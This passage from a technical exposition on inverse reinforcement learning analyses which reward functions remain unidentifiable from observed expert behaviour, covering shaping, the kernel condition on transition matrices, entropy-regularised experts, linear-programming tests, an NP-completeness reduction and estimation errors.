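Let m_s be the number of possible successors of s. The rewards for moves out of s are m_s numbers, and their averages form a space of dimension rank_s. So m_s − rank_s independent changes leave every average the same. Shaping adds |S| more dimensions. It never overlaps with redistribution, because the shaping terms remain linearly independent after averaging. The number of undetectable dimensions in r(s,s') is therefore

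|S| + Σₛ (m_s − rank_s)

When every state is reachable, no expert's behaviour in the process can reduce this number.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count |S| dimensions of shaping and |S||A|(|S|−1) of redistribution for r(s,a,s'), including the rewards of impossible transitions. This is much larger than the count for r(s,s'), mainly because each action has its own list of rewards, which only has to average to zero under that action's probabilities. With r(s,s'), one list has to average to zero under every action's probabilities.

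The table of transition probabilities determines what remains unknown about both the expert's behaviour and its reward. Observing only transitions leaves |A(s)| − rank_s dimensions of the action frequencies at s undetermined, and knowing only each action's average reward leaves m_s − rank_s dimensions of the transition rewards undetermined. In a deterministic process, every possible successor has an action that leads to it with certainty, so rank_s = m_s and no reward can be redistributed among successors without changing these averages. Randomness in the environment can help a researcher infer the expert's actions by making the rows of different actions independent, but it can also make it impossible to tell which outcomes the expert wanted.

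### When the transition probabilities change

Redistribution is harmless as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose only action b's probabilities change, so that b reaches Y half the time and X and Z a quarter of the time each. Action a is still worth 2 under both rewards. Under g, b is still worth 1, so the agent should take a. Under h, b is worth 0.5 + 3 − 0.5 = 3, so the agent should take b. The original behaviour gives no evidence about which action is right.

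Smaller changes in the probabilities can have the same effect if the redistribution is larger. The rewards −26 for X, 90 for Y and −30 for Z also average 2 for a and 1 for b under the original probabilities. If one percentage point of b's probability moves from Z to Y, b's average rises to 2.2, above a's. Skalse and Abate prove that, for rewards of the form r(s,a,s'), any change in the transition probabilities, however small, leaves some compatible rewards as far apart as possible under a metric based on how rewards rank policies.

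Limiting the size of the rewards reduces this risk. If every reward lies between −B and B, moving a share δ of an action's transition probability changes the action's average reward by at most 2Bδ. B has to be set relative to the differences in value between actions, because optimal behaviour doesn't reveal the overall scale of the reward.

When the reward has the form r(s,a,s'), redistribution can give an action any new average reward if its row of transition probabilities has changed. Skalse and colleagues prove this by noting that two different probability rows are linearly independent, so the rewards for the next states can be chosen to have one average under the old row and any other under the new one. Batra uses the same fact to recover the dynamics from optimal actions. If two transition functions differ in a row at a state with at least two actions, some transition reward averages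 0 under one row and 1 under the other, and this changes which actions are optimal.

Rewards of the form r(s,s') are less fragile. Redistribution affects an action's new average only if the action's new row is not a linear combination of the old rows at that state. For example, if b changes to an even mixture of the old a and b, its new average is 1.5 under both g and h. The revised b in the earlier example is not a combination of the old actions, because it reaches Y more often than either of them did.

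Shaping causes no such trouble if the learner keeps it in the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and the discount factor stays the same. If the learner instead averages it into r(s,a) under the old P, the result differs from the original by a redistribution, which is why shaped state-action rewards can fail under new dynamics.

Using r(s,a) from the start removes redistribution from the set of candidate rewards, but the researcher still may not know what the expert wants. In the example, the researcher would record 2 for a and 1 for b and still recommend a after the change, which is wrong if the true reward is h. Skalse and colleagues point out that a restricted form effectively assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on the next state, which may not be justified.

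### A slippery grid

A state reward would have the same problem in the small example, since only s leads to X, Y and Z, so we could attach the rewards to those states instead. State and transition rewards differ more when an agent can enter each state from many others. Skalse and Abate describe a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that an agent leaving on the right comes back on the left. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. They describe two rewards, R₁ and R₂, that depend only on the direction of the move. The following numbers have the properties they describe.

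| Move | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. An expert that always tries to go right is therefore optimal under both. If the grid stops being slippery, every move is straight, and going right is still optimal under R₁, but going left is optimal under R₂.

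If equal numbers of runs start in each cell, an expert that always goes right visits all the cells equally often, and so does an agent that picks its direction at random. The expert's state marginal is therefore in the relative interior of the set of achievable marginals, so only trivial state rewards can explain the expert.

On a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each cell has eight possible successors and four independent rows. A reward r(s,s') has 800 entries, and behaviour can never determine 500 of its dimensions, 100 from shaping and 400 from redistribution. A state reward has 100 entries and leaves only two dimensions undetermined, a constant and a bonus for the white squares of a checkerboard. The bonus doesn't affect behaviour because every action has the same chance of moving the agent to a square of the other colour, whether or not the grid is slippery. State rewards avoid the ambiguity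 between R₁ and R₂ only because they can't represent a preference for moving in one direction.

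## Which potential-shaping changes remain undetectable

On the slippery grid, shaping accounts for 100 undetermined dimensions of r(s,s'), but a state reward has only two. Most shaping terms depend on the action or the next state, so assuming a state reward rules them out. A few shaping terms are themselves state rewards, and no behaviour in the process can show whether the true reward contains them.

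### Shaping terms that depend only on the state

For any function v, adding the shaping term v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)v(s') to a reward r(s,a) gives another reward of the same form, so all |S| dimensions of shaping remain undetectable. The same is true of rewards r(s,s'), to which we can add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for any Φ. This doesn't change when actions are not observed. If some expert in the fibre is optimal under a reward, it remains optimal when we add a shaping term, so the enlarged reward set is also closed under all |S| dimensions of shaping. In extreme cases it is closed under other changes as well. For example, if all the actions in each state are duplicates, every expert fits the data and the enlarged set contains every reward.

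A state reward can absorb a shaping term only if the term is the same for every action. Its first part, v(s), always is. Its second part is the same for every action only if the agent's choice has no effect on the expected value of v at the next state. Let P_a be the transition matrix of action a. The condition is

(P_a − P_b)v = 0

at every state and for every pair of actions available there. Let K be the space of all functions v that satisfy it. Each v in K gives the surviving change

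z(s) = v(s) − γ(P_a v)(s)

and any available action a gives the same answer. Constants are always in K, because the expected value of a constant doesn't depend on anything. Different functions v give different changes z, by the same argument that showed the flow equations to be independent, so the undetectable state rewards form a space with the same dimension as K.

These changes remain undetectable even if the rest of the reward depends on actions. Batra proves that if every action is optimal in every state under a state reward z, then adding z to any reward r(s,a) leaves the optimal actions unchanged. Adding z shifts the value of every action in state s by v(s), where v is the optimal value function for z alone, so the order of the actions stays the same.

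### The dimension of the state image

The space K also determines the dimension of D, the polytope of achievable state marginals:

dim D = |S| − dim K

To prove this, suppose a state reward f is perpendicular to every direction in which D extends. All policies have the same return f·d, so f is constant on M when written as a reward on state-action pairs. Since every state is reachable, only shaping terms are constant on M, so f(s) = v(s) − γ(P_a v)(s) for some v and every available action a, which requires v to be in K. Conversely, every v in K gives a state reward that is constant on M and therefore perpendicular to D. The state rewards perpendicular to D are thus exactly the undetectable ones, and they form a space of dimension dim K.

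In the earlier example where states 1 and 2 lead to the absorbing states 3 and 4, the only condition on v is v(3) = v(4). K has three dimensions, so D has one, which agrees with the line segment we found. On the slippery grid, K has two dimensions and D has 98.

We can now count what pooled state visits leave open about behaviour as well. M has Σₛ|A(s)| − |S| dimensions, so a generic fibre of the state marginal has

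Σₛ|A(s)| − 2|S| + dim K

dimensions. Each extra dimension of K therefore costs the researcher twice, once in what the visits reveal about the policy and once in what the policy could reveal about a state reward.

A computer can find K by stacking the differences between the transition rows of the actions at each state into a matrix. K is the set of vectors that this matrix sends to zero, so the rank of the matrix equals dim D. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) state in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that K contains only constants exactly when this rank is |S| − 1. A state with |A(s)| actions contributes at most |A(s)| − 1 independent differences. If only ten of a process's 100 states offer a choice, each between two actions, then D has at most ten dimensions, and at least 90 dimensions of the state rewards are undetectable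 whatever the expert does.

K is also large when part of the state is outside the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues consider exogenous variables, such as the weather or the stock market, whose next value depends only on their current value. They prove that a state-action reward is not identifiable up to a constant in such a process, however many experts are observed. For state rewards, any function of the exogenous variable alone is in K, and the resulting changes z include every reward for that variable. If a farmer's enjoyment of rain adds to the rest of the reward, it can't affect any decision, so nobody can infer it from how the farmer works.

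One of their test environments is a grid in which the wind pushes the agent one step further after each move, and each new wind direction is an independent random draw. Suppose the grid has 100 cells and four wind directions, giving 400 states. The agent can influence which cell it enters next but not the wind it will find there. Any v that averages to zero over the wind in every cell is therefore in K. These functions form a space with three dimensions per cell, or 300 in total, and constants add one more. We can at best learn from behaviour how much the agent likes each cell on average over the wind, not whether it prefers a particular cell when the wind blows from the north.

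### Linking states that follow a common state

In a deterministic process, the condition on v is that v(x) = v(y) whenever one action leads from some state s to x and another leads from s to y. Two states are linked if some state can be followed by either of them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The links divide the states into groups. A function v is in K exactly when it is constant on each group, so dim K is the number of groups. A state that nothing leads to forms a group of its own.

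Consider a process with four states in which states 1 and 2 can each be followed by 3 or 4, and states 3 and 4 can each be followed by 1 or 2. Runs start in each state equally often, and γ = 0.9. The groups are {1,2} and {3,4}, so K has two dimensions. Taking v = (1,1,0,0) gives

z = (1, 1, −0.9, −0.9)

An agent that starts in state 1 or 2 receives 1, then −0.9 discounted to −0.81, then 1 discounted to 0.81, and so on. Everything after the first reward cancels, so the total is 1. An agent that starts in state 3 or 4 gets a total of 0, and the agent's choices affect neither total.

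The table shows what z does to the reward (0, 2, 1, 0).

| State | Reward | Value | Reward plus z | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13.26 | 1 | 14.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 15.26 | 3 | 16.26 |
| 3 | 1 | 14.74 | 0.1 | 14.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 13.74 | −0.9 | 13.74 |

With either reward, the agent goes to 3 from states 1 and 2, and to 2 from states 3 and 4. But state 3 has a higher reward than state 1 before the change and a lower one after it. A researcher who learns a state reward here can compare states 1 and 2, or states 3 and 4, but not a state in one pair with a state in the other. Adding any equal bonus to both states in a pair is undetectable, because every policy spends every other step in that pair.

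Suppose the agent can also stay in state 1. State 1 can then be followed by 1, 3 or 4, which links the two pairs. This puts all four states in one group, so only constants remain undetectable, and D gains a third dimension. An agent whose only reward is z would stay in state 1 forever and collect 10 in total, whereas alternating from state 1 would yield only 1.

A single self-loop is enough in this process because each pair was already a group. In general, lacking a fixed period is not enough. Cao and colleagues use a process in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The agent can return to A in two steps or three, so the process has no fixed period, but only B and C are linked. Adding 1 to the reward of A and subtracting 0.9 from the reward of B changes no decision, because B always leads to A and no other state does.

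Cao and colleagues use this process to study a different problem, in which each run has a known last step and the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. They prove that a fixed reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the runs are long enough (seven steps suffice here), the reward at the end is known, and the record includes actions. A deadline helps because the run can end before the cancellation is complete. An agent whose run ends just after B has lost the 0.9 and never receives the 1, so the change affects what it does near the end.

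Walls have a similar effect to a self-loop. If the 10 by 10 grid wraps around at its edges and every move is straight, each move takes the agent to a square of the other colour on a checkerboard, so the two colours form separate groups. If the grid has walls and a blocked agent stays where it is, a corner cell can be followed by itself or by its neighbours, which links the colours. Rolland and colleagues find that their rank condition holds on a walled grid of 100 cells where the agent sometimes drifts to a random neighbouring cell. The drift doesn't depend on the action, so it shrinks all the differences between rows by the same factor and leaves K unchanged.

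### From decomposability to the kernel condition

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the linking criterion in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn rewards that remain valid when the dynamics change. They call a process "decomposable" if all its states are linked, where two states are linked if some state can reach either of them with positive probability in one step. They claim that if a process is decomposable and the true reward depends only on the state, any state reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true reward up to a constant. Their expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus.

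Fu and colleagues' proof begins with two state rewards that lead to the same policy and shows that they differ by γE[f(s')] − f(s) for some function f. Since the difference can't depend on the action, they conclude that f must have the same value at all the states that can follow s. This is correct when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, only the expected value of f has to be the same for every action, so f itself can vary among the possible next states.

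Cao and colleagues write that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays, and that the condition is too weak on some readings. Their counterexample is a process with only one action, in which every state can follow every other. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour carries no information about its reward. K contains every function because there are no pairs of actions to compare.

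The problem can arise even when the agent has real choices. In the slippery grid, every cell has four distinct actions. An agent that tries to go right can land on a square of either colour, since a straight move changes colour and a diagonal move doesn't, so all the cells are linked. But the bonus for white squares is still undetectable, so the learned reward can differ from the true one by more than a constant.

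The corrected condition in Cao and colleagues' paper is that only constant vectors v satisfy (P_a − P_b)v = 0 for every pair of actions a and b. They prove that if some state reward explains an entropy-regularised expert, this condition is necessary and sufficient for identifying the state reward up to a constant. They call it a condition on kernels, where the kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero.

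The simpler linking criterion gives the right answer if transitions are deterministic, or if the number of linearly independent rows at each state equals the number of possible next states (rank_s = m_s in the earlier notation). In the second case, we can combine differences between rows to compare any two possible next states separately, just as we could with deterministic actions. The slippery grid meets neither condition.

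When neither condition holds, links still give a lower bound on the dimension of K. Let S₁ be a group that doesn't contain every state, and let S₀ be the set of states that lead into it. Every transition out of S₀ goes to S₁, because all the states that can follow a common state are in the same group. Cao and colleagues point out that adding c to the reward in S₀ and subtracting c/γ from the reward in S₁ (a state in both sets receives both changes) has no effect on decisions. This is the change z for a function v that equals −c/γ on S₁ and zero elsewhere. K therefore has at least as many dimensions as there are groups, and it has more if random transitions prevent the agent from choosing between linked states.

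Later work deals with the gap in different ways. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents Fu and colleagues' algorithm, but all its theorems about the algorithm assume deterministic dynamics. Batra arrives at the same subspace of state rewards while studying which transition probabilities an observer could recover from optimal actions.

The gap probably had no effect on Fu and colleagues' test with random transition matrices. Their processes had 16 states and four actions, and their method recovered the true state reward up to a constant from demonstrations that included actions. Such a process has 48 differences between rows, and if 15 of these differences are independent, K contains only the constants. This condition holds with probability one when the rows come from a continuous distribution. It is more likely to fail in processes with a regular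 structure, such as grids, or with variables that the agent can't influence.

### Slack, scale and the entropy bonus

An exactly optimal expert leaves more than K undetermined, because a reward can also change in ways that affect the values of actions without changing which one is best. Skalse and Abate note that Ng and Russell studied exactly optimal experts with state rewards, while Cao and colleagues analysed ambiguity for entropy-regularised experts with state-action rewards. The table separates these two assumptions for the case where the expert's actions are recorded and the researcher knows the weight of the entropy bonus.

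| Expert | What remains unknown in r(s,a) | What remains unknown in r(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | shaping by any v, scale, slack | shaping by v in K, scale, slack |
| Entropy-regularised | shaping by any v | shaping by v in K |

The alternating process with a self-loop at state 1 shows the slack. There, z is no longer a shaping term, so adding enough of it can change the optimal policy. Suppose we start with the reward (0, 2, 1, 0) and add k times z. Going from state 1 to state 3 is then worth 13.26 + k, and staying in state 1 forever is worth 10k, so the expert's policy remains optimal until k reaches about 1.47. A negative k makes staying less attractive, so we can subtract any positive multiple of z without changing the policy. For a change in K, we can add or subtract any multiple, whatever reward we start from.

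The feasible set of state rewards is therefore the undetectable changes in K added to a cone that contains no complete line. If the expert's marginal is a vertex of D, this cone has |S| − dim K dimensions, so even when K contains only constants, a researcher learns inequalities between rewards but not their values. The cone also contains every positive multiple of each reward in it, so the reward's scale is undetermined. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that positive scaling and shaping both preserve exactly optimal policies, but only shaping preserves entropy-regularised ones. Doubling the reward makes an entropy-regularised expert choose the better action more often, so a researcher can infer the scale from the expert's behaviour, but only if they know the weight β of the entropy bonus.

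Such an expert also removes the slack, because the frequency with which it takes an inferior action reveals how much worse that action is. If its reward depends only on the state, its choices satisfy

β log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] V(s')

where V is its value function, including the entropy bonus. In a deterministic process, the right-hand side is γ times the difference in value between the two next states. Each choice thus measures one difference in V, and a chain of links adds up these differences between any two states in the same group. No choice compares states in different groups. V is therefore known up to one constant per group, and the reward is known up to the changes from K.

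For rewards of the form r(s,a), all |S| dimensions of shaping remain undetectable. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for finite horizons and very general state and action spaces. In that setting, a change in the reward preserves the entropy-regularised behaviour exactly when it is a shaping term plus a change to rewards that the expert collects with probability zero.

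A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor reduces the ambiguity in r(s,a) to the dimension of K. A change that neither expert's behaviour reveals has to be a shaping term under both discount factors, so

v₁ − γ₁P_a v₁ = v₂ − γ₂P_a v₂

for every action a. Rearranging gives v₁ − v₂ = P_a(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂). The left-hand side is the same for every action, so γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ must be in K. Rolland and colleagues prove the case in which K contains only constants, and remark that the condition for identifying r(s,a) from two such experts is the same as Cao and colleagues' condition for identifying a state reward from one.

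Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the regularised model is equivalent to a standard econometric model in which the agent optimises exactly but receives a private random bonus for each action at each step. The agent therefore need not be deliberately random. The two models give identical choice probabilities if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. To measure differences in value, the researcher must know how much the bonuses vary, but not their average, which shifts the value of every action equally. If the assumed spread is twice the true spread, all the inferred differences in value are twice as large as they should be.

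Even with the right model, a change that is close to K can be very hard to detect. Cao and colleagues point out that the stability of their identification results depends on how well-conditioned the linear equations are. Suppose that an attempt to stay in state 1 of the alternating process succeeds only 1% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to state 3. K still contains only constants. But if β = 1 and V is higher by 1 in state 1 than in state 3, the expert choosing between an attempt to stay and a direct move to 3 attempts to stay 50.2% of the time. With recorded actions, a researcher needs about 49,000 of these choices to bring the standard error down to the gap between 50.2% and 50%. Without recorded actions, the researcher can distinguish only the rare successful attempts from moves to 3, and needs about 10 million choices.

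In principle, though, exact state visits are enough to determine the policy of an entropy-regularised expert with a state reward. Every occupancy measure in the expert's fibre earns the same reward, so the expert's must have the highest entropy in the fibre. Only one does, because the discounted entropy is strictly concave once the state marginal is fixed. The policy then determines the reward up to the changes from K.

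This result assumes a state reward. Pooled visits can't test that assumption, because every marginal in the relative interior of D can come from some entropy-regularised expert with a state reward. Ordered transitions can contradict it. In the original alternating process, states 3 and 4 lead to the same two next states, so an expert with a state reward goes to state 2 with the same probability from each. If the expert goes to state 2 from state 3 but to state 1 from state 4, no state reward explains its choices. When the equations have no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit, which finds the value function that makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

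## Computing the reward sets and estimating them from data

In the gridworld with 11 copies of each action, just ten cells give the fibre about 26 billion corners, too many to compute the enlarged reward set by going through them all. Checking whether one given reward belongs to the set is much easier.

### Testing a given reward

Suppose the researcher knows P and the exact marginal. Three numbers determine whether all, some or none of the occupancy measures in the fibre are optimal for a reward r. They are the highest return over M and the highest and lowest returns over the fibre, and each is the value of a linear program. The programs over the fibre have the same flow equations as M, plus one equation for each observed frequency d(s) or ρ(s,s').

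A reward is in the enlarged set if its highest return over M equals its highest return over the fibre, because some expert that fits the data is then optimal. It is in the robust set if its highest return over M equals its lowest return over the fibre, because every expert that fits the data is then optimal. Each test requires solving two linear programs.

The table shows the tests applied to the four-state example, where the researcher sees only state visits and the expert goes from state 1 to state 3 and from state 2 to state 4.

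| Reward | Highest over M | Highest over fibre | Lowest over fibre | Enlarged set? | Robust set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(1→3) = 2, r(2→4) = 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | yes | no |
| r(1→4) = 2, r(2→3) = 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | yes | no |
| r(3) = 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | no | no |
| r(3) = 1, r(1→4) = 9, r(2→4) = 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | yes |

The true expert is optimal under the first reward and the worst policy under the second, but the three numbers are the same for both rewards.

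With ordered transitions, the researcher can solve a small program for each state instead of one over the whole fibre. The researcher computes the optimal values under r and keeps only the actions with zero penalty in each state. Then r is in the enlarged set exactly when, at every visited state, the observed next-state distribution is a mixture of those actions' transition rows.

### Searching for a reward

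Often the researcher has no candidate to test and wants to find a reward that fits. If the reward depends only on the state, this is a single linear problem. The researcher looks for a reward f and a function v that satisfy

v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)v(s') ≥ f(s) for every s and a

(1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s) = Σ d(s)f(s)

These are the certificate conditions for an optimal expert, written for a state reward. The marginal d is given, so both conditions are linear in the unknowns.

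The reward f = 0 always satisfies them. To find a more informative reward, let d̄ be the marginal of a policy that chooses its actions at random, limit f to values between −1 and 1, and maximise f·(d − d̄). The maximum is positive exactly when a non-trivial state reward fits, since d̄ is in the relative interior of D. In Batra's two-state example, the maximum is about 0.26 for the expert that always takes b, and the solution gives state 1 a reward of 1 and state 0 a reward of −1. For the expert that takes a in state 0 and b in state 1, the maximum is zero.

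A researcher with a prior guess at the reward can look for the closest reward that fits. Chan and colleagues note that such problems remain linear programs when distance is measured by the sum of the absolute differences or by the largest absolute difference.

The researcher can also search the robust set with linear programs. For each pair (s,a), the researcher maximises μ(s,a) over the fibre. If the maximum is zero, no expert in the fibre uses the pair. A robust reward can penalise only these unused pairs, so one more linear program finds a robust reward with any further linear properties.

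Searching the enlarged set is harder. Suppose the researcher knows that two motors cost the same to run, or that no action costs more than 1, and wants a reward r(s,a) that respects this and fits the data. The unknowns are r, v, the penalties w and the hidden expert's occupancy measure μ. They must satisfy

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)v(s') − w(s,a), with w ≥ 0

μ in the fibre, and w·μ = 0

The last condition multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem bilinear. If the expert's actions were recorded, μ would be known and the condition would be linear.

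As in the certificate for a known expert, w·μ = 0 means that w or μ is zero at every pair, a condition called complementary slackness. We can express this choice with a variable b(s,a) that is either 0 or 1:

μ(s,a) ≤ b(s,a)

w(s,a) ≤ W(1 − b(s,a))

The expert may use an action if b(s,a) = 1, in which case its penalty must be zero, but can't use it if b(s,a) = 0, in which case it may have a penalty. The constant W must be large enough to allow every valid penalty. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, W = 2/(1−γ) is enough, because no state's value exceeds 1/(1−γ) in absolute value. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly, though the solution time may grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

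### Partial inverse optimisation

Buchheim and Duer (2026) study a general version of this search in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*. They consider a linear program whose objective and right-hand side depend on parameters that can be chosen subject to given linear inequalities. They also fix a target set of solutions. The optimistic version of their problem is to decide whether some choice of parameters puts at least one optimal solution in the target set, while the pessimistic version requires every optimal solution to be in it.

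In our case, the linear program maximises r·μ over M with a fixed right-hand side. The rewards are the parameters, and the target set contains all vectors with the observed marginal. The optimistic version of the problem is to determine whether the enlarged set contains a reward that meets the researcher's constraints.

The pessimistic version differs from the robust set. It requires every optimal policy to fit the data, whereas a robust reward makes every policy that fits the data optimal. The first reward in the table above meets the pessimistic condition, because its only optimal policy is the true expert's, but it isn't robust. The zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it is robust but fails the pessimistic condition. A learner who wants to reproduce the observed state visits, whichever optimal policy the planning software returns, needs a reward that meets the pessimistic condition.

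Buchheim and Duer classify these problems by difficulty. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer when given a suitable hint. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time. The results in the table hold for both versions. "Standard form" means the constraints are equations in non-negative variables, like the flow equations that define M.

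| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard form, target is one complete solution | solvable in polynomial time |
| Target is any polyhedron | in NP |
| Only the objective is adjustable, target requires one variable to be zero | NP-complete |
| Standard form, target gives the values of all but ℓ variables | polynomial time for fixed ℓ, with a factor of 2^ℓ |

Buchheim and Duer's first, second and fourth results hold for every linear program of the stated form, so they apply to occupancy polytopes, although Buchheim and Duer don't discuss decision processes. The first result applies when the records include actions. The second shows that the constrained search of the enlarged set is in NP.

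The fourth result comes from trying every set of zeros among the free variables and solving a linear system for each. The observed marginal adds linear equations to each system, so the argument for the optimistic version still holds. Suppose that transitions are ordered, the expert's action has one duplicate in each of ten visited states, and the data identify the action everywhere else. Then 20 entries of μ are free, and the method solves up to 2²⁰ systems, about a million. Going through the corners of the fibre takes only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear programs, because each corner uses one of the two copies in each of the ten states.

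The NP-completeness result shows only that some general linear programs lead to hard problems. It doesn't automatically apply to occupancy polytopes, which could have been an easier special case.

### A decision process that is hard to search

They are not easier, and we can show this by turning Buchheim and Duer's proof into a decision process. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT has n variables and a list of clauses, each made of three statements of the form "variable i is true" or "variable i is false". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one correct statement.

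Every run begins in a state with two actions, "stop" and "go". Stopping ends the run and earns γ(1 − 1/(4n)). Going earns nothing and leads to one of n states with equal probability. State i has two duplicate actions, which both end the run and earn xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. The researcher knows only that xᵢ is between 0 and 1 and that, for each clause, the rewards for its three literals sum to at least 1. Here xᵢ is the reward for "variable i is true" and 1 − xᵢ is the reward for "variable i is false". The record shows that the expert always goes.

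Going is optimal if the larger of the two rewards, averaged over the n states, is at least 1 − 1/(4n). The larger rewards can then fall short of 1 by at most ¼ in total, so in every state one reward is at least ¾ and the other is at most ¼. We call variable i true if xᵢ ≥ ¾ and false otherwise. The three rewards in a clause sum to at least 1, so they can't all be ¼ or less, and at least one statement in the clause is correct. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies all the clauses gives suitable rewards if we set xᵢ to 1 when variable i is true and 0 when it is false.

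Finding a reward in the enlarged set that meets given linear constraints is therefore NP-complete, whether the data are state visits or ordered transitions. The difficulty comes from constraints that link the rewards of different states. Without constraints, the researcher can pick one expert from the fibre and use any reward in that expert's normal cone.

### Errors in the transition probabilities

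Researchers often have to estimate P, and a small error can greatly change the set of compatible state rewards. Metelli and colleagues give a two-step example. In state s₀, action a₁ leads to s₊ with probability ½ + δ/4 and to s₋ otherwise, while a₂ leads to each with probability ½. The expert takes a₁, which is optimal for a state reward exactly when r(s₊) ≥ r(s₋). Suppose the researcher instead estimates the probability of reaching s₊ under a₁ as ½ − δ/4. The absolute errors in the row for a₁ add up to only δ, but a₁ now appears less likely than a₂ to reach s₊, so the estimated condition for a₁ to be optimal is r(s₊) ≤ r(s₋).

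Metelli and colleagues measure the change with the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set. They limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference in any entry. The reward with r(s₊) = 1 and r(s₋) = −1 is in the true set. The closest reward in the estimated set gives both states 0, so it is at distance 1. The Hausdorff distance is therefore at least 1, however small δ is.

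Neither set is thin here, since each contains half of all the state rewards. To see why one replaces the other, consider rewards that may depend on actions. Under the true dynamics, a₁ is optimal if

r(s₀,a₁) − r(s₀,a₂) + (δ/4)(r(s₊) − r(s₋)) ≥ 0

The estimation error reverses the sign of δ, which tilts the boundary of this set only slightly. But the first two terms cancel for state rewards, so these rewards all lie very close to the boundary, and the tilt moves half of them out of the set and the other half in.

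If rewards may depend on actions, an extra reward of δ/2 for a₁ offsets the error. More generally, Metelli and colleagues prove that the unrestricted feasible set moves by at most twice the horizon times the largest error in any row of P, if the researcher knows which actions the expert plays.

Estimation error can also leave a restricted set empty. Metelli and colleagues consider rewards under which the expert's action must be better than the alternative by a margin of at least β. In their example, a₁ can have a higher immediate reward and also leads to s₊ more often in the true process. Over a long horizon, the second advantage can raise the possible margin from 2 to 4. If the estimate gives both actions the same probability, ½, of reaching s₊, only the immediate advantage of 2 remains, and no reward meets a margin of 4. Their proof uses this estimate, but the example states one below ½,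 with which exchanging the rewards of s₊ and s₋ would restore the margin.

A researcher who sees only states would use the observed share of runs that reach s₊, which is ½ + δ/4. The table shows the results for three errors in P. When no policy in the estimated process produces the observed share, the researcher uses the nearest share that some policy does produce.

| Estimated chance of s₊ under a₁ and a₂ | Result with recorded actions | Result with state visits |
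|---|---|---|
| ½ − δ/4 and ½ | r(s₊) ≤ r(s₋) | r(s₊) ≥ r(s₋) |
| ½ + δ/2 and ½ | r(s₊) ≥ r(s₋) | r(s₊) = r(s₋) |
| 0.55 + δ/4 and 0.55, with δ < 0.2 | r(s₊) ≥ r(s₋) | r(s₊) ≤ r(s₋) |

With recorded actions, the answer is right as long as the estimate ranks the two actions correctly. With state visits, the levels of the estimated probabilities must also be right. In the second row, the observed share falls inside the range that the estimated process allows, and the set of compatible rewards shrinks from a half-space to a thin slice.

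### Visit frequencies estimated from samples

Sampling errors in the marginal cause the same problems. In Batra's example, the expert that always takes b has d(1) = 0.541, the highest value any policy can reach. If the estimate is slightly too high, the fibre is empty. If it is slightly too low, the estimated marginal is in the relative interior of D, and only constant state rewards fit.

When D has fewer than |S| − 1 dimensions, the estimate will usually lie outside D. In the four-state example, every policy has d(1) = d(2) = 0.05, but sample frequencies will rarely equal these values.

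Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, connect this situation with the separation problem, which looks for a hyperplane with a given point on one side and a given polytope on the other. If the estimated marginal is outside D, such a hyperplane exists, and its direction is a state reward under which the estimate has a higher return than every policy. But that reward may reflect only noise in the estimate. For example, if state 1 makes up 5.2% of the sample, a bonus of 1 for state 1 gives the estimate a return of 0.052 and every policy a return of 0.05. This bonus separates the estimate from D but does not affect which policy is best.

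It is safer to replace the estimate d̂ with the closest achievable marginal before looking for rewards. A linear program finds this marginal by minimising Σₛ |d̂(s) − Σₐ μ(s,a)| over μ in M. This corrects estimates outside D, but it doesn't change an estimate that has moved into the interior of D.

### Allowing a tolerance

Accepting rewards under which the expert is nearly optimal helps with both kinds of error. Kim and colleagues show that their tolerance of ε for recorded state-action data keeps the feasible set linear. For state visits, we can do the same by replacing the equation in the state-reward problem with

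(1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s) − Σ d̂(s)f(s) ≤ ε

The estimate d̂ doesn't have to be the marginal of any policy.

The sampling error determines how large ε should be. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute errors in d̂ add up to at most η. Both d̂ and the true marginal d sum to one, so f·d̂ and f·d differ by at most η/2. With ε = η/2, the relaxed set contains every state reward in this range that fits the true marginal. Under any reward in the set, the expert's true return is within η of the best possible.

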